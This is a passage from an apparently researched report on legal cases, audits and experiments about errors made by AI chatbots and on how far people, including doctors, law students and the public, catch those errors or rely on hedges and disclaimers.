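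They also relied on how easily the clinic had corrected the problem. After the warning, it had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question mentioned specialists, and added a filter to suppress the German word for specialist, *Facharzt*. The court concluded from this that the clinic had enough control to be responsible. A filter that crude would stop the chatbot from giving the directors false titles, but it would also block a true statement that a doctor was a specialist.

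Aesthetify also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the website. The court nevertheless granted the association's claims in full. The clinic faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the statements. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

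DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes *Moffatt* and the Hamm case as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to static web pages. The outcomes were similar, but the legal tests were different. Moffatt had to prove negligence, reliance and a financial loss. The German association only had to show that the clinic had made misleading statements that could influence a consumer's decision, so it did not need to find a patient who had believed them. The German test is therefore better suited to catching errors before they do harm, at least where an association is willing to test chatbots and sue.

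Another German court, LG München I (2026), held Google responsible for AI summaries in its search results. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcomed the rejection of Google's defence that users can check for themselves. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority set out its position without waiting for a test case. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The guidance asks firms to have a person regularly check for hallucinations and other errors, which is firmer than most of the GPT-4 card's advice to developers.

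### New York City's wrong legal advice

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. In early 2024, reporters at the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it. THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot said businesses could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. These answers were all wrong, though landlords can refuse vouchers in rare cases. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

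These errors could do more damage than a false refund rule. An airline can refund the difference, but a city can't as easily repair the harm to a tenant turned away by a landlord. A business owner who follows the advice breaks the law, and it can deprive employees who never saw the chatbot of their tips. The reporters asked the questions themselves, so their tests do not show whether any owner acted on the answers.

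City officials had praised the chatbot's accuracy at a panel in March 2024. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city left it online after the reports came out. A senior adviser to Mayor Eric Adams compared it to the early days of the mapping service MapQuest, which had since become "almost perfected". The chatbot's purpose was to tell businesses what the rules were, but the site now advised visitors to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

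New York City officials vouched for the chatbot, kept it in use after others had shown that it gave wrong answers, and expected it to improve, which suggests that they trusted it more than its record justified. Politics may explain part of this, since Mayor Adams had promoted the project and would have found it embarrassing to withdraw. The chatbot outlasted his administration. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

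### Car dealers and bad offers

In June 2026, a chatbot called Quinn at BMW Toronto offered a customer $27,162.79 for a used car. According to the newsletter Automotive AI Summit, this was the customer's outstanding loan balance, which the chatbot had taken from the conversation and treated as the price. Because the chatbot misused a real number instead of inventing one, the error resembles misrepresented authority more than a fabricated citation. An employee revoked the offer. After the broadcaster CBC asked about it, the dealership agreed to pay the original amount and said that only people would handle buy-backs in future.

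No court had ruled on the offer, although the headline of Edelstein's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* suggests that the dealer had to pay. Automotive AI Summit goes further and wrongly claims that *Moffatt* had already settled the question for the next dealer. *Moffatt* binds no other court, even in Canada, and it concerned a false description of a policy, not an offer to buy something. A court would have to decide whether the customer and the dealer had made a contract, and whether the customer should have realised that the figure was a mistake.

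The newsletter puts an earlier episode in the same category, but the fault was different. In 2023, a user named Bakke talked an American Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into offering a Tahoe, a large and expensive car, for a dollar. The chatbot did not mislead Bakke about the price, because he was trying to make it agree to something absurd. Nor was this a case of overreliance, since no sensible person would expect to get a Tahoe for a dollar, and a claim like Moffatt's would fail for lack of reasonable reliance.

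The remedies also differ. Giving a chatbot accurate documents may help it describe a refund policy correctly, but may not stop a determined user from steering the chatbot away from them. A dealer can solve that problem more simply by not letting the chatbot make offers, as BMW Toronto did.

### How often are the answers wrong?

Few organisations publish error rates for their customer-service bots. Wrong answers also leave fewer public traces than fake citations, which judges may write about in their decisions, because a customer who believes an invented rule may simply pay. Some of the best available figures come from auditors in New York and Canada.

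New York's technology office claimed that the MyCity chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) objected that the office had counted recorded prompts instead of the questions people had asked. Using the number of questions, the auditors calculated accuracy rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out answers that it classed as having "room for improvement".

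The auditors and the city reported very different levels of dissatisfaction because they used different denominators. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 of them clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, 50 choosing thumbs-down. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, but that figure covers only people who clicked a button, and unhappy users are probably more likely to do so. The city put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all the chatbot's responses, which treats everyone who clicked nothing as content. Neither percentage is a good measure of accuracy, because ratings, like the user flags in OpenAI's training data, miss the errors that nobody notices.

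Many of the problems the auditors found were failures to answer. The chatbot did not answer 23 questions about government services, out of 48 that it should have handled according to the city's analysis. One of the 23 asked who the mayor was. When the auditors asked about disposing of business rubbish, it first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. It couldn't help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but could when they reworded the request. The auditors worried that this would particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

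These failures are frustrating, but less dangerous than telling a landlord to break the law. After the 2024 reports, the city improved some answers and apparently restricted the questions the chatbot would accept, so the refusals may be partly a side effect of reducing false statements. In its summary of the audit, the New York City Comptroller (2025) recommended structured red teaming to find inaccurate and inconsistent responses. By then, the chatbot had been available to the public for more than two years.

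In Canada, auditors tested the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, alongside other AI tools and the agency's telephone staff. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives these results for general questions:

| Who or what answered | Accurate answers |
|---|---|
| Charlie | 2 of 6 |
| Other publicly available AI tools | 5 of 6 |
| Telephone staff, individual taxes | 17% |
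| Telephone staff, business taxes | 54% |
| Telephone staff, benefits | 56% |

Charlie was a rule-based chatbot at the time, not a generative one, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). Its poor score supports the view that Air Canada's chatbot could have given its wrong answer without a language model. The general-purpose AI tools scored higher, but with only six questions, each answer changes the score by 17 percentage points, so the test is far too small to measure the difference precisely.

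The figures for human staff are more surprising, and they weaken the usual advice to check with a person. However, they come from the auditors' own test calls, and staff did better on a representative sample of recorded calls from the public. In that sample, half of the general answers about individual taxes were accurate, as were 93% of the answers about a caller's own account. Staff were also hard to reach, with only 18% of calls getting through to an agent within 15 minutes in the 2024–25 financial year. Someone with a simple tax question might reasonably try the chatbot first, even knowing that it makes mistakes.

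The agency replaced Charlie with a generative version in November 2025. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that the new version was about 90% accurate in the agency's own tests before release, while the old one had at one point met a 70% threshold. If both figures are right, this is a large improvement. But Canadians had asked Charlie more than 18 million questions since its launch, and a 10% error rate over that many questions would mean 1.8 million wrong answers.

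The agency said it could not confirm the new chatbot's accuracy in real use without reviewing every conversation, but a random sample would give a good estimate. The auditors had just assessed the agency's telephone staff that way, using 153 recorded calls.

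## Do professionals catch AI errors in controlled studies?

In experiments, doctors and other professionals often score higher with AI advice than without it, but they also accept some of its mistakes. Researchers can measure how often this happens because they know which answers are wrong and can count how many of them participants accept. Court decisions can't be used to estimate that rate, because judges write only about errors that somebody found.

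### How researchers measure overreliance

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they count decisions. They measure overreliance as the share of wrong AI advice that people follow, and underreliance as the share of right advice that they reject. A doctor who accepts all the advice scores 100% on overreliance and 0% on underreliance, so neither measure is very informative alone.

You can't tell much about overreliance from a rise in the average score. Suppose a group of doctors gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right without help, then answers 100 similar questions with a program that is right on 90. They reject 9 of the program's 90 right answers, which is 10% underreliance, and accept 8 of its 10 wrong ones, which is 80% overreliance. They still get 83 questions right, 13 more than before, by accepting 81 right answers and rejecting 2 wrong ones.

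In general form, the sum is:

share correct = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Here a is the share of questions the program gets right, u is underreliance and o is overreliance. When a is 0.9, overreliance can affect only a tenth of the questions. Even if the doctors had followed all ten wrong answers, they would still have scored 81.

Published rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed sides to agree with the AI 67 times, 38 times from right to wrong and 29 times from wrong to right. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right,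 so the experts must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

Another difficulty is that a doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice and count only the cases where it differs from that answer. This gives a cleaner measure, but only for people who already have an opinion, unlike Schwartz in *Mata*, who had none when he asked ChatGPT for cases.

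### Doctors who received planted errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early example, a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The product was a simulation. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the least experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. For the most experienced, it fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were responding to suggestions labelled as AI, however, and did not converse with a chatbot.

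A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, comes closer to the situation OpenAI warned about. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, use ordinary reference sources, or ignore the AI. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

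The physicians given unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That would be a serious loss of accuracy, but it would also mean physicians usually resisted the wrong advice or never looked at it. The published summary doesn't give the share of wrong advice they followed, so this is only an estimate.

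The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It shows that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with correct advice, and that 20 hours of training did not remove the difference.

### When the model makes its own mistakes

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared consultants working with and without GPT-4, in an experiment involving 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

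The mistakes in that experiment were GPT-4's own, but the researchers had picked a problem likely to produce them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) instead drew a sample of questions and accepted whatever mistakes the model made. Their system, CORA, used retrieval-augmented generation to answer dermatology questions from clinical guidelines and a textbook, and showed the passages it had based each answer on.

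Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first gave their own answer. Then they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 improving and only one getting worse. When the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, the physician kept the wrong answer in 61 of 171 decisions (36%). When the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35%). The rates of underreliance and overreliance were therefore about equal. Chanda and colleagues point out that the physicians did not defer blindly, since they would then have accepted nearly everything.

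The physicians' opinion of the cited passages made a large difference:

| | Physician thought a passage supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected CORA's right answer | 28 of 121 (23%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Gave up own right answer for CORA's wrong one | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The physicians caught almost every error when the passages looked irrelevant, but they usually accepted a wrong answer when a passage seemed to support it. They did not reliably notice when a passage concerned the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to settle the question, a problem lawyers would call misrepresented authority.

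In *Mata*, LoDuca signed the filing without looking at any of the decisions. The dermatologists, by contrast, had the sources in front of them and had to judge each one before continuing, yet they still missed the errors. Telling people to check the citations may therefore work well against fabricated cases but less well against real cases that don't support the point.

The numbers in the table are small, however. One cell has only 23 decisions, so the true rate of giving in could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 83%. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated a passage more generously because the answer had already persuaded them. Only an experiment that varied the quality of the citations could separate these explanations.

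### Doctors who did worse than the model alone

In one of the best-known medical trials, physicians may have ignored good advice from GPT-4, a problem that none of the eight claims in OpenAI's card covered. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether GPT-4 helps physicians diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 physicians, about half of them still in specialist training. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only ordinary resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

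The scores don't establish that the physicians saw good advice and rejected it. A physician who asks a chatbot a narrow question may never see the answer it would have given to the whole case. Using the tool poorly in this way isn't quite the same as underreliance.

Later trials found clearer benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed more accurately with AI than with ordinary resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial showed that a physician using AI necessarily does better than the AI alone.

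The dermatology figures show how this can happen. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so a physician who always copied it would have beaten the 82.6% that physicians achieved with its help. The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's mistakes but were wrong in 67 decisions where CORA was right.

On these questions, the reviewers added more errors than they removed, which is a problem for anyone who sees human review as the main safeguard, as OpenAI suggested for high-stakes uses. But Chanda's team had told them not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other outside sources. Human review usually involves more than rereading an answer and the passages the program selected, and a physician free to look things up might have caught many more of CORA's mistakes. A simple score also counts all mistakes equally, although a missed cancer is far more harmful than an unnecessary cream.

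### Law students and invented sources

The experiments closest to the court cases used law students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had students complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work without knowing which work was done with GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

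In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves real sources. The 127 students each completed six assignments, such as a client email or a legal memo. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

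Both tools improved work quality on four of the six assignments and raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five. The quality gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), but the evidence on accuracy was mixed. If AI improves the writing more reliably than the facts, a supervising lawyer has less reason to suspect that a memo contains errors.

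The students' finished work contained 11 hallucinations when they used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent. Needham reports that students made about as many such errors without AI as with Vincent. Each student did two assignments with each tool, so there should have been about 250 assignments per tool. Even with o1-preview, that is only about one hallucination for every 23 assignments.

That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how good the students were at catching errors. The final count would be 11 if o1-preview invented 100 things and the students removed 89, which would make them excellent reviewers, or if it invented 12 and they removed one, which would mean they hardly checked. To measure overreliance, the researchers would also need to know how many false statements the students saw.

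In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students used AI to revise memos they had written without it. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. The students had only 20 minutes for the revision, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author had commented on a draft of the study. The researchers advised lawyers not to use AI when they are short of time or mentally tired, though lawyers facing a deadline are probably the most tempted to use it.

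### Does expertise protect people?

OpenAI warned that people working outside their expertise would struggle to spot mistakes. The experiments support this, but they also show experts missing errors in their own fields.

In the mammography study, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI advice more often. But the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The dermatologists who used CORA were answering questions about their own speciality, and 20 of the 46 had practised for at least ten years since finishing their training.

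Doctors have done better in some studies. *Black Box Warning* describes research on automated readings of real patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians caught most of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but accepted them in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots.

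Expertise probably helps most when a person can judge the answer directly, as when a cardiologist looks at the recording and disagrees with the machine. The review of medical education also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, so even an expert would be vulnerable on an unfamiliar or complicated question.

Medical experiments may therefore be a poor guide to fabricated citations, which, as in *Mata*, a database search can expose without any specialist knowledge.

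### How far planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors are useful because researchers know where they are and can show every participant the same ones, but they are much more frequent than many real errors. Half the cases in the flawed-advice group of Qazi's trial contained a planted error, as did 30% of the last 40 mammograms. CORA, whose errors were not planted, was wrong in 12.5% of decisions.

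People may read an AI's answers more carefully after catching a bad one, and may stop checking after seeing 50 good ones. If so, experiments with frequent planted errors underestimate how many errors people would miss in everyday work.

Studies that plant errors may also overestimate the harm, because programs tend to fail on questions that people find difficult too. Before they saw any advice, the dermatologists were right in 73% of the decisions where CORA would be right, but in only 52% of those where it would be wrong. A researcher can plant an error in an easy case that the doctor would otherwise have got right, so planted errors can lower the average score more than real ones. But real errors occur where people are least able to catch them. In the 44 decisions where physician and program were both wrong at first, no physician ended up with the right answer.

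These differences have opposite effects, and we can't tell from the existing trials which matters more. The trials also don't closely resemble ordinary work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks. Participants have no patient waiting and no client paying by the hour. They also know they are being studied, which may make them more careful than usual.

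### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

OpenAI also warned that users might lose important skills or fail to develop new ones, but it offered no evidence. The main medical evidence since then comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in these studies marks possible growths on the screen. It isn't a language model, so the results are relevant to dependence on AI in general rather than to hallucination.

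In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

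Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop appeared at all four centres and remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers suspected that doctors who get used to the tool become less focused when they work without it.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the number of colonoscopies changed along with the use of AI, nearly doubling from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued that a heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate, in a comment that Science Media Centre Spain (2025) republished from its British counterpart. Budzyń and colleagues had acknowledged the increase. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent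 looking, so they couldn't tell whether the doctors were rushing.

They also considered it unlikely that such experienced doctors' skills would change much over a few months for unrelated reasons. But by the same reasoning, three months is a surprisingly short time for AI to erode decades of practice. A temporary loss of attention seems more plausible than a loss of ability.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the change more favourably in a letter to the journal titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They called it "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and direct their attention elsewhere. They considered this safe as long as hospitals preserve the ability to work without the tool, for instance by scheduling regular practice with it switched off. That policy may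 be sensible, but the Polish results don't show that the doctors improved at anything else. Budzyń and two co-authors replied in the same correspondence that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies: first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The Norwegians counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of this table are comparable, not the levels:

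| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Even with the AI switched on, the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas than they had before it was introduced. Either they had become less attentive whether or not the AI was on, or something else, such as the mix of patients or the workload, had lowered the overall detection rate. The second possibility strengthens Osmani's objection.

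Pedersen and colleagues explain the different results mainly by timing. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI from day to day, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss might therefore disappear after the tool is gone. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

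The Norwegian evidence is weaker for beginners. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The group also had about two more years of experience by then, and that experience could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI.

The Minnesota trial offers some evidence about legal reasoning. Half of its students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise a legal rule from five sources, and the others did this without AI. Midwest Frontier AI explains that all the students then worked without AI to answer six questions from memory and write a memo applying the rule to a client's problem. The researchers had expected the students who used AI to understand the rule less well, but those students understood it no worse and wrote better memos.

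Minnesota Law presents this as a sign that early use of AI strengthened the students' independent reasoning. But the students could consult their own summaries while writing the memo, and those who had used AI had much better summaries. Their advantage may have come from those summaries rather than from clearer thinking. The study also covered a short sequence of tasks, and the paper warns that skills might still fade with long-term use, especially among new lawyers who never learn to work through a hard question by themselves.

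## Do warnings and hedging make people check?

OpenAI named two existing safeguards against overreliance on GPT-4, documentation and hedging in the model's answers, and hoped that companies building on the model would add notices for their users. None of these corrects errors, so they help only if readers act on them. In experiments, people often become more doubtful without getting much better at finding mistakes.

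People can doubt an answer without checking it. A lawyer who reads that ChatGPT can be inaccurate might become more sceptical and still cite a case it supplied without looking it up. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they focused on scepticism, verification or reliance.

Documentation is the hardest safeguard to test, because it can only help people who read it. Schwartz did not remember any of the warnings that ChatGPT showed to new users. The physicians in Qazi's trial still did worse with flawed advice after their training, but the trial had no untrained group, so nobody can tell how much the training helped. Most experiments test hedges and notices, which appear next to the answer.

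### Hedges inside the answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. Participants could use any resource they liked. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional search engine. The answers were lightly edited responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong.

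For one of the AI groups, the answers never hedged. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no guide to whether the answer was wrong. The table gives their statistical estimates:

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
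|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| Correct overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Based the answer on their own web search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw no hedges ended up with its answer about two-thirds of the time, while those who saw first-person hedges did so about half the time. The overall improvement from impersonal hedges was smaller and could be due to chance. People with no AI did best, but only because this AI was wrong on half the questions, a much higher error rate than that of most products.

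The last row is the most relevant to whether people check. Nearly everyone without AI searched the web, while most people with it did not. Hedges did not clearly change how often a group searched overall, but they did affect which answers people looked up. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. So hedges prompted some checking, but participants still did not search for about two-thirds of the hedged answers.

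Each answer also came with links to its sources. Across the AI groups, participants said they relied on their own reading of the links in 64% to 72% of cases, but they clicked on a link in only 31% to 35%. One participant said it was enough for a link's title to agree with the AI's answer. A lawyer who checks only that a case name sounds right makes the same mistake.

### Does hedging make people trust the model more?

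OpenAI suspected that hedging can lead users to trust a model too much. One danger is that they come to treat an answer without a hedge as safe. Kim's experiment is a reasonable test of whether this happens quickly, since many of the wrong answers had no hedge.

The trust ratings don't support the suspicion. Participants rated the system about equally trustworthy with and without hedges, and first-person hedges made them less willing to use it. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

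Hedging some answers did not seem to make people careless about the rest, although Kim and colleagues did not test this comparison directly. If people who saw hedges on some answers had treated the unhedged ones as safe, they should have done worse on unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge. The group that never saw a hedge got 33.0% of the questions right when the AI's answer was wrong. When a wrong answer had no hedge, people who saw first-person hedges on other answers got 43.6% right, and people who saw impersonal hedges got 32.8%. At least one participant did reason as OpenAI had feared, writing that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time".

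The experiment took about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether trust in a cautious model grows over months or whether users stop noticing its hedges, which the card also warned about. The early studies behind OpenAI's suspicion may have tested something different.

More immediately, hedges also make people less likely to accept right answers. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge reduced the share of correct responses from 94.8% to 83.1%. When the AI was wrong, the hedge raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%. If the AI is wrong half the time, the gain outweighs the loss. But if people reacted the same way to an AI that is right 90% of the time, hedging 100 answers at random would lose about 10.5 correct responses (90 × 0.117) and gain only about 1.5 (10 × 0.152). On these figures, random hedging does more harm than good once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. An accurate model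 therefore has to hedge mainly where it is likely to be wrong.

### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

Models have some of the information they would need for this. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence of three models (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) with that of people reading their answers. The models' confidence came from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, which users normally don't see. The 301 participants saw only the text and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

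The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap concerns whether confidence matches accuracy. If readers give 100 answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60 are, their error is 30 percentage points. Averaging this over all levels of confidence gives the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of answers at that level) × |average confidence − share correct|

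This error was much larger for readers than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while readers' confidence scored only 59% or 60%. Most of the useful information about errors in the models' probabilities did not reach readers.

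Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This may partly explain why the invented opinions in *Mata* looked reliable to Schwartz.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write answers that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of the models' actual confidence. To simulate a model that hedges accurately, they then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched that confidence. Both gaps narrowed. The researchers did not test a working product, but the result suggests that people can understand hedges that reflect a model's actual confidence.

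Even so, participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and people can learn that an answer is doubtful without learning the correct one. Hedging probably helps most when people can look up the answer, as a lawyer can with a case database.

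The exact words matter too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied more on the phrase "I would answer it's" than on "I'm pretty sure it's", even though the first makes no claim to certainty. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that people hear a plain statement as a confident one. A model that seldom hedges will therefore sound sure of nearly everything it says, including what it makes up.

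### A notice on every answer

Notices are easier to provide than hedges because the developer doesn't need to know which answers are doubtful. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a notice that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". This is almost the same sentence that ChatGPT displayed in 2023, which Willison had called clearly inadequate. About half of the 419 participants saw the notice. Each participant read 18 questions with answers written by GPT-3.5, of which six were genuine, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. In one set, "white" was changed to "a pale violet hue" in the subtle version and neon green in the obvious one.

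The notice had a small but useful effect. People recognised 31.8% of the subtle fabrications with it and 25.3% without it. For obvious fabrications, the figures were 57.4% and 48.4%. Their opinion of the genuine answers stayed the same, so the notice did not make them distrust everything.

People still missed most of the subtle fabrications. Choosing a rating at random would have caught 40% of them, because two of the five points on the scale counted as recognising an error. A plausible fake case citation is also more like a subtle fabrication than like the neon green example. The notice did not stop people from liking or sharing false answers either. The researchers recorded what people thought of the answers, but not whether people looked anything up.

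Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people and compared a disclaimer with two other measures. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was wrong about half the time. For one group it ended with a reminder to verify the information. A second group saw the words the model was least certain of highlighted in red, and a third saw an argument that never stated which option it supported. These are the results where the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

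| | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left unstated | 37% | 42% |

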